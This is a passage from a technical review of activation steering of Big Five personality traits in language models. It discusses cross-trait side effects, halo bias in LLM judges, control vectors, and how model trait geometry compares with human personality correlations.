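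In the Llama results under C5, one dose of the openness vector changed openness by 2.90 and extraversion by 3.00, while one dose of the extraversion vector changed openness by 1.88 and extraversion by 3.00. If the effects were linear, subtracting the extraversion vector from the openness vector would leave extraversion unchanged and raise openness by 1.02, about a third of the openness vector's original effect. The combined vector would have an overlap of −0.71 with the extraversion vector. Doing the same for all five traits would mean inverting the full matrix of effects.

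This correction requires measuring effects where they are roughly linear, which they may not be under strong steering. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the expression of a trait first rises with steering strength and then falls. It also found that another simple geometric measure, the separation between positive and negative activations, failed to predict how well steering worked.

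The formula also explains why cross-trait effects can be asymmetric. Swapping the traits replaces g_j · v_i with g_i · v_j, and the two need not be equal. In the C5 results, steering openness changed neuroticism by −3.00, but steering neuroticism changed openness by only −1.38.

### Training the vectors in sequence

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* reduces overlap between trait vectors during extraction rather than afterwards. It trains each trait's classifier partly on activations shifted by random amounts along the vectors already extracted for other traits. Because these shifts are unrelated to the new trait, the classifier learns to ignore them, which makes its weights more nearly orthogonal to the earlier vectors. The cosines between the resulting vectors were much smaller than those between independently trained ones.

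The researchers then tried to raise Llama-3-8B's extraversion and neuroticism and lower its agreeableness at the same time. GPT-4 rated each trait from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and high values often indicate incoherent writing.

| Vectors | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
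| Trained independently | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| In sequence, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Training in sequence clearly helped, but the smaller cosines may not be the reason. The classifiers were also trained on activations like those that occur during combined steering, which could help even if the angles stayed the same. Steering with independently trained vectors made orthogonal by Gram–Schmidt would separate the two explanations. In the last row, vectors trained in sequence did almost nothing at random layers, so the choice of layer matters too.

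*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* extracts a direction for each combination of cognitive functions, which are personality categories based on Carl Jung's theory, instead of summing single-trait vectors. It then measures how much of each direction the single-function vectors explain. This method does not assume that the vectors are orthogonal, but the number of directions grows quickly with the number of combinations.

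### Steering agreeableness with extraversion held fixed

Feng and colleagues report much better isolation in Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the strength of their "outgoing" vector at 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2, with three runs at each setting. At layer 20, the ratings out of 100 were:

| Strength of "compassionate" | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
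| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 |

Feng and colleagues found similar results at the four neighbouring layers they tested. Extraversion never moved more than 1.2 points from its value at strength 0. On average, one unit of the vector changed agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6, a ratio of about 8.8 to 1. They call this evidence of causal independence.

The effect on extraversion was small but probably not zero, because its rating rose at every step in all five layers. The ratio of the two gains is also hard to interpret, because agreeableness started at 91 out of 100 and had little room to rise. In the last step at layer 20, agreeableness gained 2.2 points and extraversion 0.5, a ratio of only 4.4 to 1. The "outgoing" vector had also raised extraversion to 85, which may have hidden part of the cross-trait effect. The ceiling could therefore have raised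 or lowered the ratio.

The test covers one pair of traits and one direction of influence. It doesn't measure what the "compassionate" vector does to neuroticism, conscientiousness or openness, or what "outgoing" does to agreeableness. In the Llama experiment, steering agreeableness with the C5 vectors changed agreeableness by 3.67 and extraversion by 2.44, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. That comparison went from low to high agreeableness, whereas Qwen's agreeableness rating never fell below 82. Moving a model from hostile to kind may change how sociable it seems far more than moving it from kind to very kind.

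Feng and colleagues also tested "nervous" and "careless", a pair with a large overlap. Steering with "nervous" at strength 2 raised the nervousness rating from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness rating from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. At strength 1, the "nervous" vector added 7.7 points of carelessness, while the "careless" vector itself added 81. If carelessness rose steadily with strength, a cosine of 0.6 would suggest a side effect several times larger than 7.7. Overlap can therefore overstate a cross-trait effect, and vectors with no overlap can still produce one.

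These side effects added up as a linear model predicts. The "inventive" vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and the "nervous" vector alone raised it by 7.7. Applying both raised it from 2.8 to 11.2, exactly the sum of the two increases. If this held for other traits, researchers could measure each cross-trait effect once and correct for it when combining vectors, without changing the angles between them.

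### Judges whose ratings run together

Some of the measured cross-trait effects may come from a halo effect in the judge, in which a general impression of someone influences ratings of separate qualities. A good impression would lower the neuroticism rating and raise the other four.

Language-model judges do show such effects. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined popular judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria the judges were supposed to score separately. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and found that scores for different aspects of an essay reflected a common impression when the model gave them all in one response. Asking for each score in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in models than in trained human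 raters, so replacing the model with people might not remove it.

The results from Llama and Ministral look partly like a halo effect. Under C5, all 20 cross-trait effects in Ministral and 18 of the 20 in Llama go in the direction that a general good impression would produce. In the two exceptions, steering conscientiousness lowered extraversion by 1.11 and steering extraversion lowered conscientiousness by 0.38. A judge that reacted only to how likeable the answers were would not have produced these two results.

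The questions may have made a halo effect more likely. If the answers in the openness condition all responded to openness items, such as having an active imagination or few artistic interests, the judge had little direct evidence about neuroticism. Differences in fluency could also have contributed, because a judge could easily mistake broken text for the writing of a careless or anxious person. Under C5, openness answers had a fluency of about 4.4 at the high pole and 2.8 at the low pole.

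Feng and colleagues did more to check their judge. Three human experts rated 200 answers, and their average rating had a mean correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's. Judges from three companies also gave similar scores. But these checks compare ratings of the steered trait, so they don't show whether a judge can rate one trait without being influenced by another. Judges with the same halo bias would still agree with each other.

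Scoring each trait in a separate call would be a simple improvement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main experiments because earlier research recommends it for avoiding halo effects. Researchers could also measure the halo directly by giving the judge texts that differ in only one trait and seeing which other ratings change.

### Random directions and other controls

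A cross-trait effect might also come from the size of the change to the activations. Any large enough change can damage the text, which could affect several ratings at once. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is unrelated to personality. Neither the six-condition experiment nor Feng's agreeableness test includes this control.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests its steering vectors against a thorough set of controls. The steering vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. Three kinds of control vector had effects near zero: random vectors of equal length, vectors computed from the same texts with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The third kind would be especially useful for studying personality, because it could show whether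 damaged text alone makes a model seem careless or neurotic.

Random vectors may be too easy a comparison, though. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards particular word tasks. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while the comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three structured vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, higher than the intended vector's 0.544. The intended vector's effect would have looked specific if it had been compared only with a random vector, which scored 0.175.

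The natural structured comparison for a Big Five trait vector is another trait's vector, and the C5 results in Llama include this comparison. The agreeableness vector changed openness by 2.89, and the openness vector changed it by 2.90. The openness vector changed extraversion by 3.00, as much as the extraversion vector did. In these ratings, a vector's effect on its own trait is not enough to identify which trait it represents.

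## How the Big Five correlate in people

People's scores on the Big Five correlate, although psychologists have often treated the traits as independent dimensions. That independence comes from a choice in the statistical method used to derive them, and it doesn't carry over to questionnaire scores.

### Uncorrelated factors and correlated scores

That method is factor analysis, which researchers use to find a few underlying variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many questionnaire items. Rotating the factors' axes doesn't change how well they fit those correlations, so researchers need a rule for choosing a rotation. Varimax, a popular one, keeps the axes at right angles and rotates them so that each item loads strongly on as few factors as possible. Its factors are always uncorrelated, even when the traits are closely related. Oblique rotations let the angles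 change, so their factors can correlate. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack notes on his blog, Replication Index, that Lewis Goldberg, who did much to establish the Big Five, preferred varimax.

Suppose extraversion and openness scores correlate at 0.43. If we draw the scores as unit vectors whose cosine is their correlation, they are 64.5 degrees apart. We can represent the two factors as perpendicular axes placed symmetrically around the scores, so that each score is about 13 degrees from its own axis. Each score then loads 0.98 on its own factor and 0.22 on the other. The scores correlate at 2 × 0.98 × 0.22 = 0.43 even though the factors are uncorrelated, because each questionnaire scale also measures a little of the other factor.

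The Big Five traits correlate even though questionnaire design tends to reduce the correlations. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) points out that developers who want independent traits tend to select the items that differ most from each other. Jack Block, a prominent critic of the five-factor model, called the traits "impressively non-orthogonal" in 1995.

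### The ten correlations

One of the most widely used estimates comes from van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker's *The General Factor of Personality* (2010), a meta-analysis of 212 samples with 144,117 participants in total. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) reprints its ten correlations:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
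|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.26 | −0.36 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.29 | −0.43 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 0.43 |
| Neuroticism | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.36 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.43 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

*The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis corrected these averages for sampling error, unreliable scales and restricted range (samples whose scores vary less than those of the general population). The reliability correction uses Spearman's formula, which also applies to noisy trait directions. If both scales have a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.40. Raw questionnaire scores therefore usually correlate less strongly than the table shows.

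All ten correlations between the Big Five traits are positive when neuroticism is reverse-scored as emotional stability, and they average 0.31. The largest is 0.43, so even the two most correlated traits share only 18% of their variance. Many people are therefore outgoing but not curious, or tidy but unkind.

Park, Wiernik and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Analytic Five-Factor Model Personality Intercorrelations*, compared 44 meta-analytic matrices of correlations between the Big Five. They found that the correlations depend mainly on whether people rate themselves or others, and on which questionnaire they use. No single matrix therefore describes people in general, and a study that relies on one published matrix could reach substantively different conclusions with another.

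### Stability, plasticity and a general factor

In 1997 John Digman analysed these correlations in 14 studies and proposed two higher-order factors. Alpha combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and beta combines extraversion and openness. He interpreted alpha as socialisation and beta as personal growth. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002), in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, found the same grouping in 245 students and 222 members of the public. They renamed the factors stability and plasticity because they thought Digman's names described outcomes rather than basic tendencies. They took the terms from Stephen Grossberg's work on neural networks, which need to keep what they have learned while adapting to new input. They also proposed that stability depends on serotonin and plasticity on dopamine, though their data were questionnaire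 answers.

The meta-analytic matrix shows the grouping fairly clearly. The three correlations within stability are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.36, and the one within plasticity is 0.43. The six correlations between the groups average 0.25. One exception is that emotional stability correlates with extraversion as strongly as with agreeableness (0.36).

If a single factor accounts for the correlations within a group, each correlation is the product of the two traits' loadings on that factor. Three correlations are enough to determine three loadings. For agreeableness, the loading is

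√(0.43 × 0.36 / 0.43) = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.60 for emotional stability. Plasticity has only two traits, and the one correlation between them can't determine both loadings, so we also use their correlations with the three stability traits. We choose values that match the sum of these correlations for extraversion and the sum for openness. This gives loadings of 0.82 for extraversion and 0.52 for openness, and a correlation of 0.58 between the two higher-order factors. The largest error is for extraversion and emotional stability, where the model predicts a correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.36.

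The two-factor model is fragile because it depends on the between-group correlations. When these correlations are close to zero, the data barely constrain the loadings of extraversion and openness, and an estimate can easily imply an impossible value such as a negative variance. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*, a reanalysis of Digman's 14 datasets, found impossible values, poor fit or both in almost all of them.

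Since stability and plasticity themselves correlate, some psychologists put a general factor of personality above them. A person high on this factor tends to be agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable, extraverted and open. Janek Musek proposed a pyramid of this kind in 2007, with the Big Five at the base. But a single correlation between stability and plasticity isn't enough to test whether there is a general factor above them, because the pyramid fits any dataset exactly as well as a model in which the two just correlate. Musek (2017), in *The Overall Strength of the GFP*, gives one set of fit statistics for both models.

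The size of the general factor is also uncertain. In the meta-analytic matrix, the first principal component explains 45% of the variance, compared with 20% if the traits were uncorrelated, but a principal component includes variance specific to single traits and so overstates what the traits share. Musek prefers omega hierarchical, the share of variance in a total score due to a general factor. For this matrix, it is 0.52 with three intermediate factors and 0.47 with two. For a sample of 2,448 people who answered 50 IPIP items, it is 0.40 with three and 0.07 with two, so the general factor is not a secure finding, at least for that questionnaire.

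### Halo and desirable answers

Critics argue that much of the correlation comes from the way people fill in questionnaires. Someone with an inflated opinion of themselves may claim to be kinder, tidier, calmer, livelier and more imaginative than they are. If some people do this more than others, the five scores will correlate even when the underlying traits don't. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues included this tendency in a formal model in 2009 as a halo factor that affects a person's ratings of all five traits.

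If the traits were independent and halo made up 31% of the variance in every corrected score, all ten correlations would be 0.31, the average in the table. Correcting for unreliability doesn't remove halo, because someone who flatters themselves on one extraversion item probably does so on the next, and the correction treats anything consistent across items as real.

Halo alone can't produce the whole pattern, though, even if it affects some traits more than others. If halo were the only source of the correlations, the extraversion–openness correlation times the agreeableness–conscientiousness correlation would equal the extraversion–agreeableness correlation times the openness–conscientiousness correlation, but the first product is 0.18 and the second is 0.05. A single shared component can't explain the BIG5-CHAT overlaps for the same reason. Anusic's model therefore keeps alpha and beta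 alongside halo.

DeYoung and colleagues (2002) measured desirable responding with questionnaires about common misdeeds, such as lying, gossiping and littering, which some people deny more than is plausible. Stability predicted these denials with a standardised coefficient of 0.98 among students and 0.69 in the community sample. DeYoung and colleagues read this as evidence that stable people conform more. Replication Index's *when personality psychologists are high* (2019) argues that response tendencies are a more natural explanation. The main argument for DeYoung's reading is that correcting self-reports for desirable responding tends to make them agree less with observers' ratings, which would be strange if the misdeed scales measured only bias.

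Item wording can have a similar effect. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* argues that personality items often mix how frequently someone does something with how well they do it. For example, going to many parties isn't enough for someone to agree with the IPIP item "Am the life of the party." People who see themselves as capable can therefore score higher on several traits at once.

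### Several informants for one person

Ratings from other people can help separate halo from personality. If a person rates their own extraversion and a friend rates their agreeableness, the person's self-flattery affects only one of the two scores. Suppose two traits correlate at 0.40 in self-reports, but at only 0.10 when the person rates one trait and a friend rates the other. Some of this drop occurs because the two raters disagree about each trait. If their ratings of each trait correlate at 0.5, dividing 0.10 by 0.5 corrects for this disagreement and gives 0.20. Half of the original correlation would then be specific to the rater.

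DeYoung ran a study of this kind in 2006, with four informants per person, and modelled each trait as what the four reports had in common. The Big Five still correlated, and stability and plasticity both appeared. In the 2019 post, however, Schimmack calls this study strong evidence that evaluative bias inflates the correlations, and Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Order Plasticity Factor* (2020) uses the multi-rater data to argue against plasticity. These readings conflict less than they seem to, at least for stability, because a correlation can shrink without disappearing when several people do the rating.

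Even agreement among informants doesn't entirely rule out a halo effect, because friends and relatives talk to each other, and a person's good reputation could raise the ratings they receive on every trait.

### Items that blend traits

Ashton, Lee and colleagues offered another explanation in 2009 that does not assume raters are biased. Many characteristics belong partly to two traits. Enthusiasm, for example, relates to both extraversion and agreeableness. If a questionnaire counts it only towards extraversion, the extraversion score also partly reflects agreeableness, so the two scores correlate.

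Scores on two independent traits can correlate noticeably even if each scale measures only a little of the other trait. If each scale contains b units of the other trait for every unit of its own, the formula for the overlap between difference-of-means directions also gives the correlation between the scores, apart from noise, with b in place of ρ. When b is 0.2, the correlation is 0.38. Blends with opposite signs can cancel, so the effect on a particular pair of traits depends on the questionnaire.

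Richardson, Bates and colleagues (2025), in *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*, tested this explanation in a national sample of 1,791 American adults who rated themselves on trait adjectives. They compared a model that ties each item to one trait with a flexible model that lets every item load on all five. In the flexible model, 35 secondary loadings were above 0.10, about a third of all those possible. This model fitted much better, with a comparative fit index of 0.969 against 0.845, where 1 is perfect. All ten correlations between traits were smaller in the flexible model, and the one between neuroticism and agreeableness fell almost to zero.

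Richardson and colleagues conclude that the general factor is probably an artefact, but their results are mixed. Adding a general factor improved the fit further, to 0.981, and omega hierarchical was 0.79, just below the 0.80 they had set as adequate. The stronger evidence against a factor covering all five traits is that three of the four neuroticism items barely loaded on it.

The choice of rotation also affects how much correlation is left. In the earlier example, two traits correlated at 0.43 with no secondary loadings described the same scores as two uncorrelated factors with secondary loadings of 0.22. The poor fit of the restricted model shows that some items in this survey are blends. But once a model allows blends, the choice of rotation partly determines whether what two traits share appears as a correlation or as secondary loadings. Richardson's group checked two rotation methods,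 and the small correlations with neuroticism appeared under both.

In a related reply to Ashton, Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues say that blended items and a general factor are two ways to model correlations that both sides accept as real. They prefer the general factor on theoretical grounds, and so implicitly concede that the correlations alone can't show which model is right.

### Does the general factor predict anything?

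Defenders of the general factor therefore look for evidence outside questionnaires. They interpret the factor as social effectiveness, the ability to behave in ways other people value. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues cite studies in which a general factor extracted from self-reports predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance, the number of new customers salespeople attracted, and how often people had been arrested. They question whether faking good answers on a personality test could explain the link with arrests. They also argue that rewording items to make them less flattering may remove real content, because socially effective behaviour is desirable by definition.

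The link between the general factor and fewer arrests is evidence that the factor reflects more than people rating themselves favorably. It doesn't show that a single factor underlies the traits, because a sum of conscientiousness and agreeableness would presumably also predict fewer arrests, even if those two traits had separate causes.

The same paper's main result can support either side. Across 142 data sources and 36,268 people, the general factor correlated at 0.85 with emotional intelligence measured by questionnaire, but only at 0.28 with emotional intelligence measured by tests that have better and worse answers. If the factor is social skill, it should correlate with tests of that skill, and to some extent it does. Halo, where people who flatter themselves on one questionnaire also do so on another, could explain the much higher correlation with questionnaires. But the questionnaires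 and tests also measure different things and correlate only modestly with each other, so halo may not explain the whole gap.

Goldberg's description of the hierarchy is consistent with both interpretations. In *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, he places the Big Five at the highest level that still describes behaviour, with only general evaluation (good to bad) above them.

### Impressions of other people

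Psychologists also study which traits people *believe* occur together, as distinct from which traits actually do. Someone who hears that a new colleague is warm will probably expect them to be generous too, even without having seen them be generous. Psychologists call such expectations implicit personality theory.

In 1968, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan mapped which traits people think go together. They asked people to sort trait words into groups that belonged together in one person, then used multidimensional scaling to place words that were often grouped together close to each other on a map. The map had two main directions, one from socially bad to socially good (roughly "cold" to "warm") and the other from intellectually bad to intellectually good (roughly "foolish" to "intelligent"). Later researchers call these dimensions warmth and competence.

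*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* uses a far larger dataset, from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters. After filtering, the researchers had average ratings of 2,000 characters on 414 scales, such as cowardly to brave, and they correlated every pair of scales across the characters. When they randomly split the volunteers in half, the correlation matrices from the two halves correlated at 0.998 on average.

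The quiz's design also limits the halo effect from individual raters. Each volunteer rated only about 20 random combinations of character and scale per session, so a character's bravery and kindness ratings came mostly from different people, and one fan's love of Hermione Granger could hardly create a correlation between them. Biases that most viewers share would still affect the correlations, as would screenwriters' habits. For example, clever villains may be more common on screen than in real life. The researchers describe the matrix as the structure of people's impressions, not of the characters' true dispositions.

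Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that impressions of this kind contaminate ordinary personality ratings. According to their systematic distortion hypothesis, people who rate someone from memory can't recall enough behaviour to answer every item, so they fill the gaps with traits similar in meaning to those they remember. For example, a teacher who remembers a pupil as talkative may also rate the pupil as sociable. Shweder and D'Andrade compared ratings from memory with records made as the behaviour happened and with judgements of how similar the words were in meaning. The correlations among the remembered ratings resembled the similarities in meaning more than they resembled the correlations in the recorded behaviour.

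The correlations may still be real. "Talkative" and "sociable" may have become similar in meaning because people who talk a lot usually do seek company, in which case the similarity in meaning summarizes many observations. Records made on the spot are also noisy, which makes them match anything else less closely.

### Why either structure could appear in text

Language models learn from human writing, which contains both structures. People describe themselves in diaries, forum posts and dating profiles, as flatteringly as they would on a questionnaire, so a model could learn something like the meta-analytic matrix. They also describe each other in novels, reviews and gossip, where impressions and word meanings determine which traits go together. A model learns to predict all of this text, including the halo that psychologists would want to remove when measuring personality.

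Stability and plasticity predict different pairings for some traits than warmth and competence do. Stability and plasticity group conscientiousness with agreeableness and extraversion with openness, and both pairs correlate at 0.43 in the questionnaire matrix. Under warmth and competence, extraversion should go with agreeableness, because being sociable and being kind are both socially good. Conscientiousness should go with openness, because being hardworking and being imaginative are closer to intellectually good. Those pairs correlate at only 0.26 and 0.20.

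## Does the model's pattern match the human one?

All ten overlaps that Bhandari and colleagues published have the same sign as the corresponding correlations in the human meta-analysis. The two sets of numbers correlate at 0.92.

### Ten pairs of traits

Most of that 0.92 comes from the signs of the overlaps. If all ten overlaps had been the same size, with a minus sign on the four neuroticism pairs, the correlation would have been 0.96, even though equal overlaps would not show which traits are more strongly related than others. When neuroticism is scored in reverse, as emotional stability, the correlation falls to 0.32.

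The choice of human data makes little difference. The uncorrected averages from the same meta-analysis, which van der Linden and colleagues reprint, also give 0.32. A Chinese version of the 44-item Big Five Inventory, from *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*, gives 0.36.

| Pair | Overlap in the model | Human meta-analysis | Chinese questionnaire |
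|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, openness | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Emotional stability, openness | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion, emotional stability | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Agreeableness, openness | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness, conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
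| Conscientiousness, openness | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness, extraversion | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The two human columns correlate with each other at 0.86, much more strongly than the model correlates with either. The model's match also depends heavily on the first row, extraversion and openness. Without that row, its correlation with the meta-analysis is 0.12.

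An ordinary significance test doesn't apply to these correlations because it assumes independent data points, and each of the five traits appears in four of the ten pairs. The Mantel test (Mantel, 1967) instead shuffles the trait names in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the correlation after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the one with the true names.

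Five traits have only 120 possible orderings, few enough to check them all. With emotional stability, 24 of the 120 orderings give a correlation of at least 0.32, for a p-value of 0.20. With neuroticism as originally scored, 7 orderings give a correlation of at least 0.92, for a p-value of 0.06 despite the high correlation.

One of the better orderings swaps extraversion and openness, which raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.56. In people, extraversion has an average correlation of 0.30 with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and openness has an average of 0.19 with the same three traits. In the model, the averages are 0.25 for extraversion and 0.40 for openness. So the model's openness direction relates to these three traits more like extraversion does in people.

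### Two higher-order factors or one

If the model organised the traits into stability and plasticity, overlaps within each group would be larger than overlaps between the groups. They are larger, averaging 0.50 within groups and 0.32 between them, compared with 0.41 and 0.25 in people. Of the ten ways to divide five traits into a group of three and a group of two, this one has the highest within-group average in both the model and people. In the model, though, it is only slightly higher than the average for grouping agreeableness with conscientiousness and the other three traits together (0.495 against 0.488). The difference between the same two divisions is larger in people (0.41 against 0.35).

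The two-factor model also fails to give valid loadings for the BIG5-CHAT matrix. The method that gave plausible loadings for the human matrix gives openness a loading of 1.05 on plasticity, which is impossible here because the factor would have to explain more than 100% of the variance in openness.

A single general factor fits the overlaps better. With loadings of 0.85 for emotional stability, 0.60 for agreeableness, 0.58 for openness, and 0.50 for conscientiousness and extraversion, it reproduces eight of the ten overlaps to within 0.06. The exceptions are extraversion with openness, where it predicts 0.29 and the actual overlap is 0.68, and extraversion with conscientiousness, where it predicts 0.25 and the actual overlap is 0.04. Five loadings fitted to ten numbers should get fairly close, so the factor is a convenient description of the matrix, but the fit is only weak evidence that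 it exists.

Human data show a somewhat similar pattern. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* compares a general-factor model that has two extra free parameters with a model that has two correlated factors. The general-factor model had the higher comparative fit index in 18 datasets from several countries, though it also had one more free parameter. In both the human meta-analysis and the language model, a general factor underestimates the correlation between extraversion and openness the most.

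The comparison above uses only one matrix, and other extraction methods give different patterns. Feng and colleagues' vectors imply a strongly negative overlap between extraversion and conscientiousness, whereas the two traits have a correlation of 0.29 in people. Frising and Balcells report low overlaps without giving the values, so we can't tell whether the small differences between pairs follow the human pattern.

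### A comparison with 385 scales

Five traits are too few for a convincing test. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* uses 385 scales, each running between two opposites such as warm and cold. It compares the scales' directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters.

For each scale, the researchers took the five characters the volunteers had rated highest and the five they had rated lowest. They told Qwen to play one of these characters and named the trait in the instruction. For "cunning", for example, it might play Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*. Qwen described what it would do in ten everyday scenarios, answering each three times per character, which gave 150 answers per pole. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded those that didn't clearly express the intended pole. They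 averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then computed each scale's direction as the difference between the two poles' means.

The researchers compared the resulting matrix of similarities between 385 directions with the matrix of correlations between the same scales across characters. The two matrices correlate at 0.765 over 73,920 pairs of scales. When the researchers shuffled the scale names 10,000 times, the correlations averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Agreement was significant at every layer they evaluated and highest at layer 20 of 28, where Feng and colleagues found that steering worked best for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B.

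Near-synonyms could produce much of this agreement, since matching words like "friendly" and "warm" would be enough to get many pairs right. To test this, the researchers linked all scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more in absolute value, and dropped every pair connected by a chain of these links. The correlation fell only to 0.708. This control is strict, because a chain can connect scales that are not synonyms. It removed 15,297 pairs, so at least 176 of the 385 scales must have been linked to another scale.

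The agreement also holds for most individual scales. Comparing each scale's similarities to the other 384 with the human correlations gives a median match of 0.80. The match is above 0.9 for "empath–psychopath" and "mad–glad" and close to zero for "Coke–Pepsi" and "androgynous–gendered", on which raters have little basis for judging most characters.

Two components account for 59% of the variance among the directions. The first (37%) corresponds to scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy, and the second (22%) to scales such as warm–cold and kind–cruel. These closely resemble competence and warmth, the two main dimensions of people's impressions of others. Every other component accounts for less than 10%, but it takes 21 components to cover 90% of the variance, so the model's representation of personality is far from two-dimensional.

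The direction of each scale, such as cruel to kind or kind to cruel, is arbitrary, so the matrices contain both positive and negative entries. Here too, some of the 0.765 comes from matching their signs. A model that encoded only which pole of each scale was desirable would score well above zero. The comparable figure for the Big Five is therefore closer to 0.92 than to 0.32.

The existing checks address this only partly. Removing the first component from the model's directions leaves a correlation of 0.61, but the second component also runs from good to bad. Repeating the comparison with the desirable pole of every scale pointing upwards would be the equivalent of reversing neuroticism. On the other hand, if a model's directions encoded only good versus bad, they should have one dominant component, and Qwen's have two.

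### What the character names add

The comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers chose the characters using the same ratings that make up the human matrix. If volunteers rate the same villains as both cunning and treacherous, Qwen plays those villains for both scales, and the two directions are similar even if Qwen doesn't associate cunning with treachery. The final directions use 877 characters to fill 3,850 places, so each character appears about four times on average.

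The researchers tested three kinds of prompt on the 220 scales for which all of them produced enough usable answers.

| Prompt | Correlation with the human matrix |
|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 |

The trait-only result of 0.635 is the cleanest estimate of how far the model's own associations match human impressions, but it may be somewhat too low. Given only a trait, Qwen often failed to act out the unpleasant pole, and 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable answers there. When Qwen played a named character and a trait together, all 54 had enough. Names may therefore raise the correlation by producing clearer behaviour as well as by bringing in human ratings, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

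The directions capture more than the particular characters used to compute them. When the researchers computed them separately from different pairs of characters, two directions for the same scale had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different scales. They also tested whether the directions could be used to measure personality from dialogue, using quotations from 256 characters whom Qwen had not played during extraction. The resulting profiles correlated with the volunteers' ratings at a median of 0.33. For a few characters, the profile was the reverse of the human one, usually because the character talks differently from how they behave. For example, Aladdin's profile was studious and disciplined because of his clever talk, but volunteers rated him as a spontaneous goof-off.

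### From 385 scales back to five traits

The study doesn't extract the Big Five, so its 0.765 doesn't measure agreement on the five traits. Its human matrix also describes impressions instead of questionnaire scores. Impressions are organised by warmth and competence, so they should pair extraversion with agreeableness and conscientiousness with openness. Questionnaire scores instead pair extraversion with openness and conscientiousness with agreeableness.

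The BIG5-CHAT overlaps favour the questionnaire pattern, but only because extraversion overlaps more with openness (0.68) than with agreeableness (0.25). Conscientiousness overlaps equally with agreeableness and openness (0.33 each). In the larger study, by contrast, diligent–lazy helps define the first component and kind–cruel helps define the second. Principal components are at right angles, so this suggests a modest overlap between conscientiousness and agreeableness in Qwen, although a scale that loads strongly on one component can also load on the other.

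The researchers have released their data, so it would be easy to choose a few scales to represent each Big Five trait and read all ten pairwise values from both matrices. This would be the first Big Five comparison to use the same characters and adjectives for the model and the humans, though it would cover only one model.

### Steering one trait and watching the others

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* tests whether the human pattern appears in models' behaviour rather than in their geometry. The researchers steered 13 instruction-tuned models up and down on each trait, using the layer and maximum strength that had worked best. At each of ten strengths from zero to the maximum, they asked the model what it would do in various situations and scored its answers on all five traits. This gave 50 trends per model, 10 for the trait being steered and 40 for the other traits.

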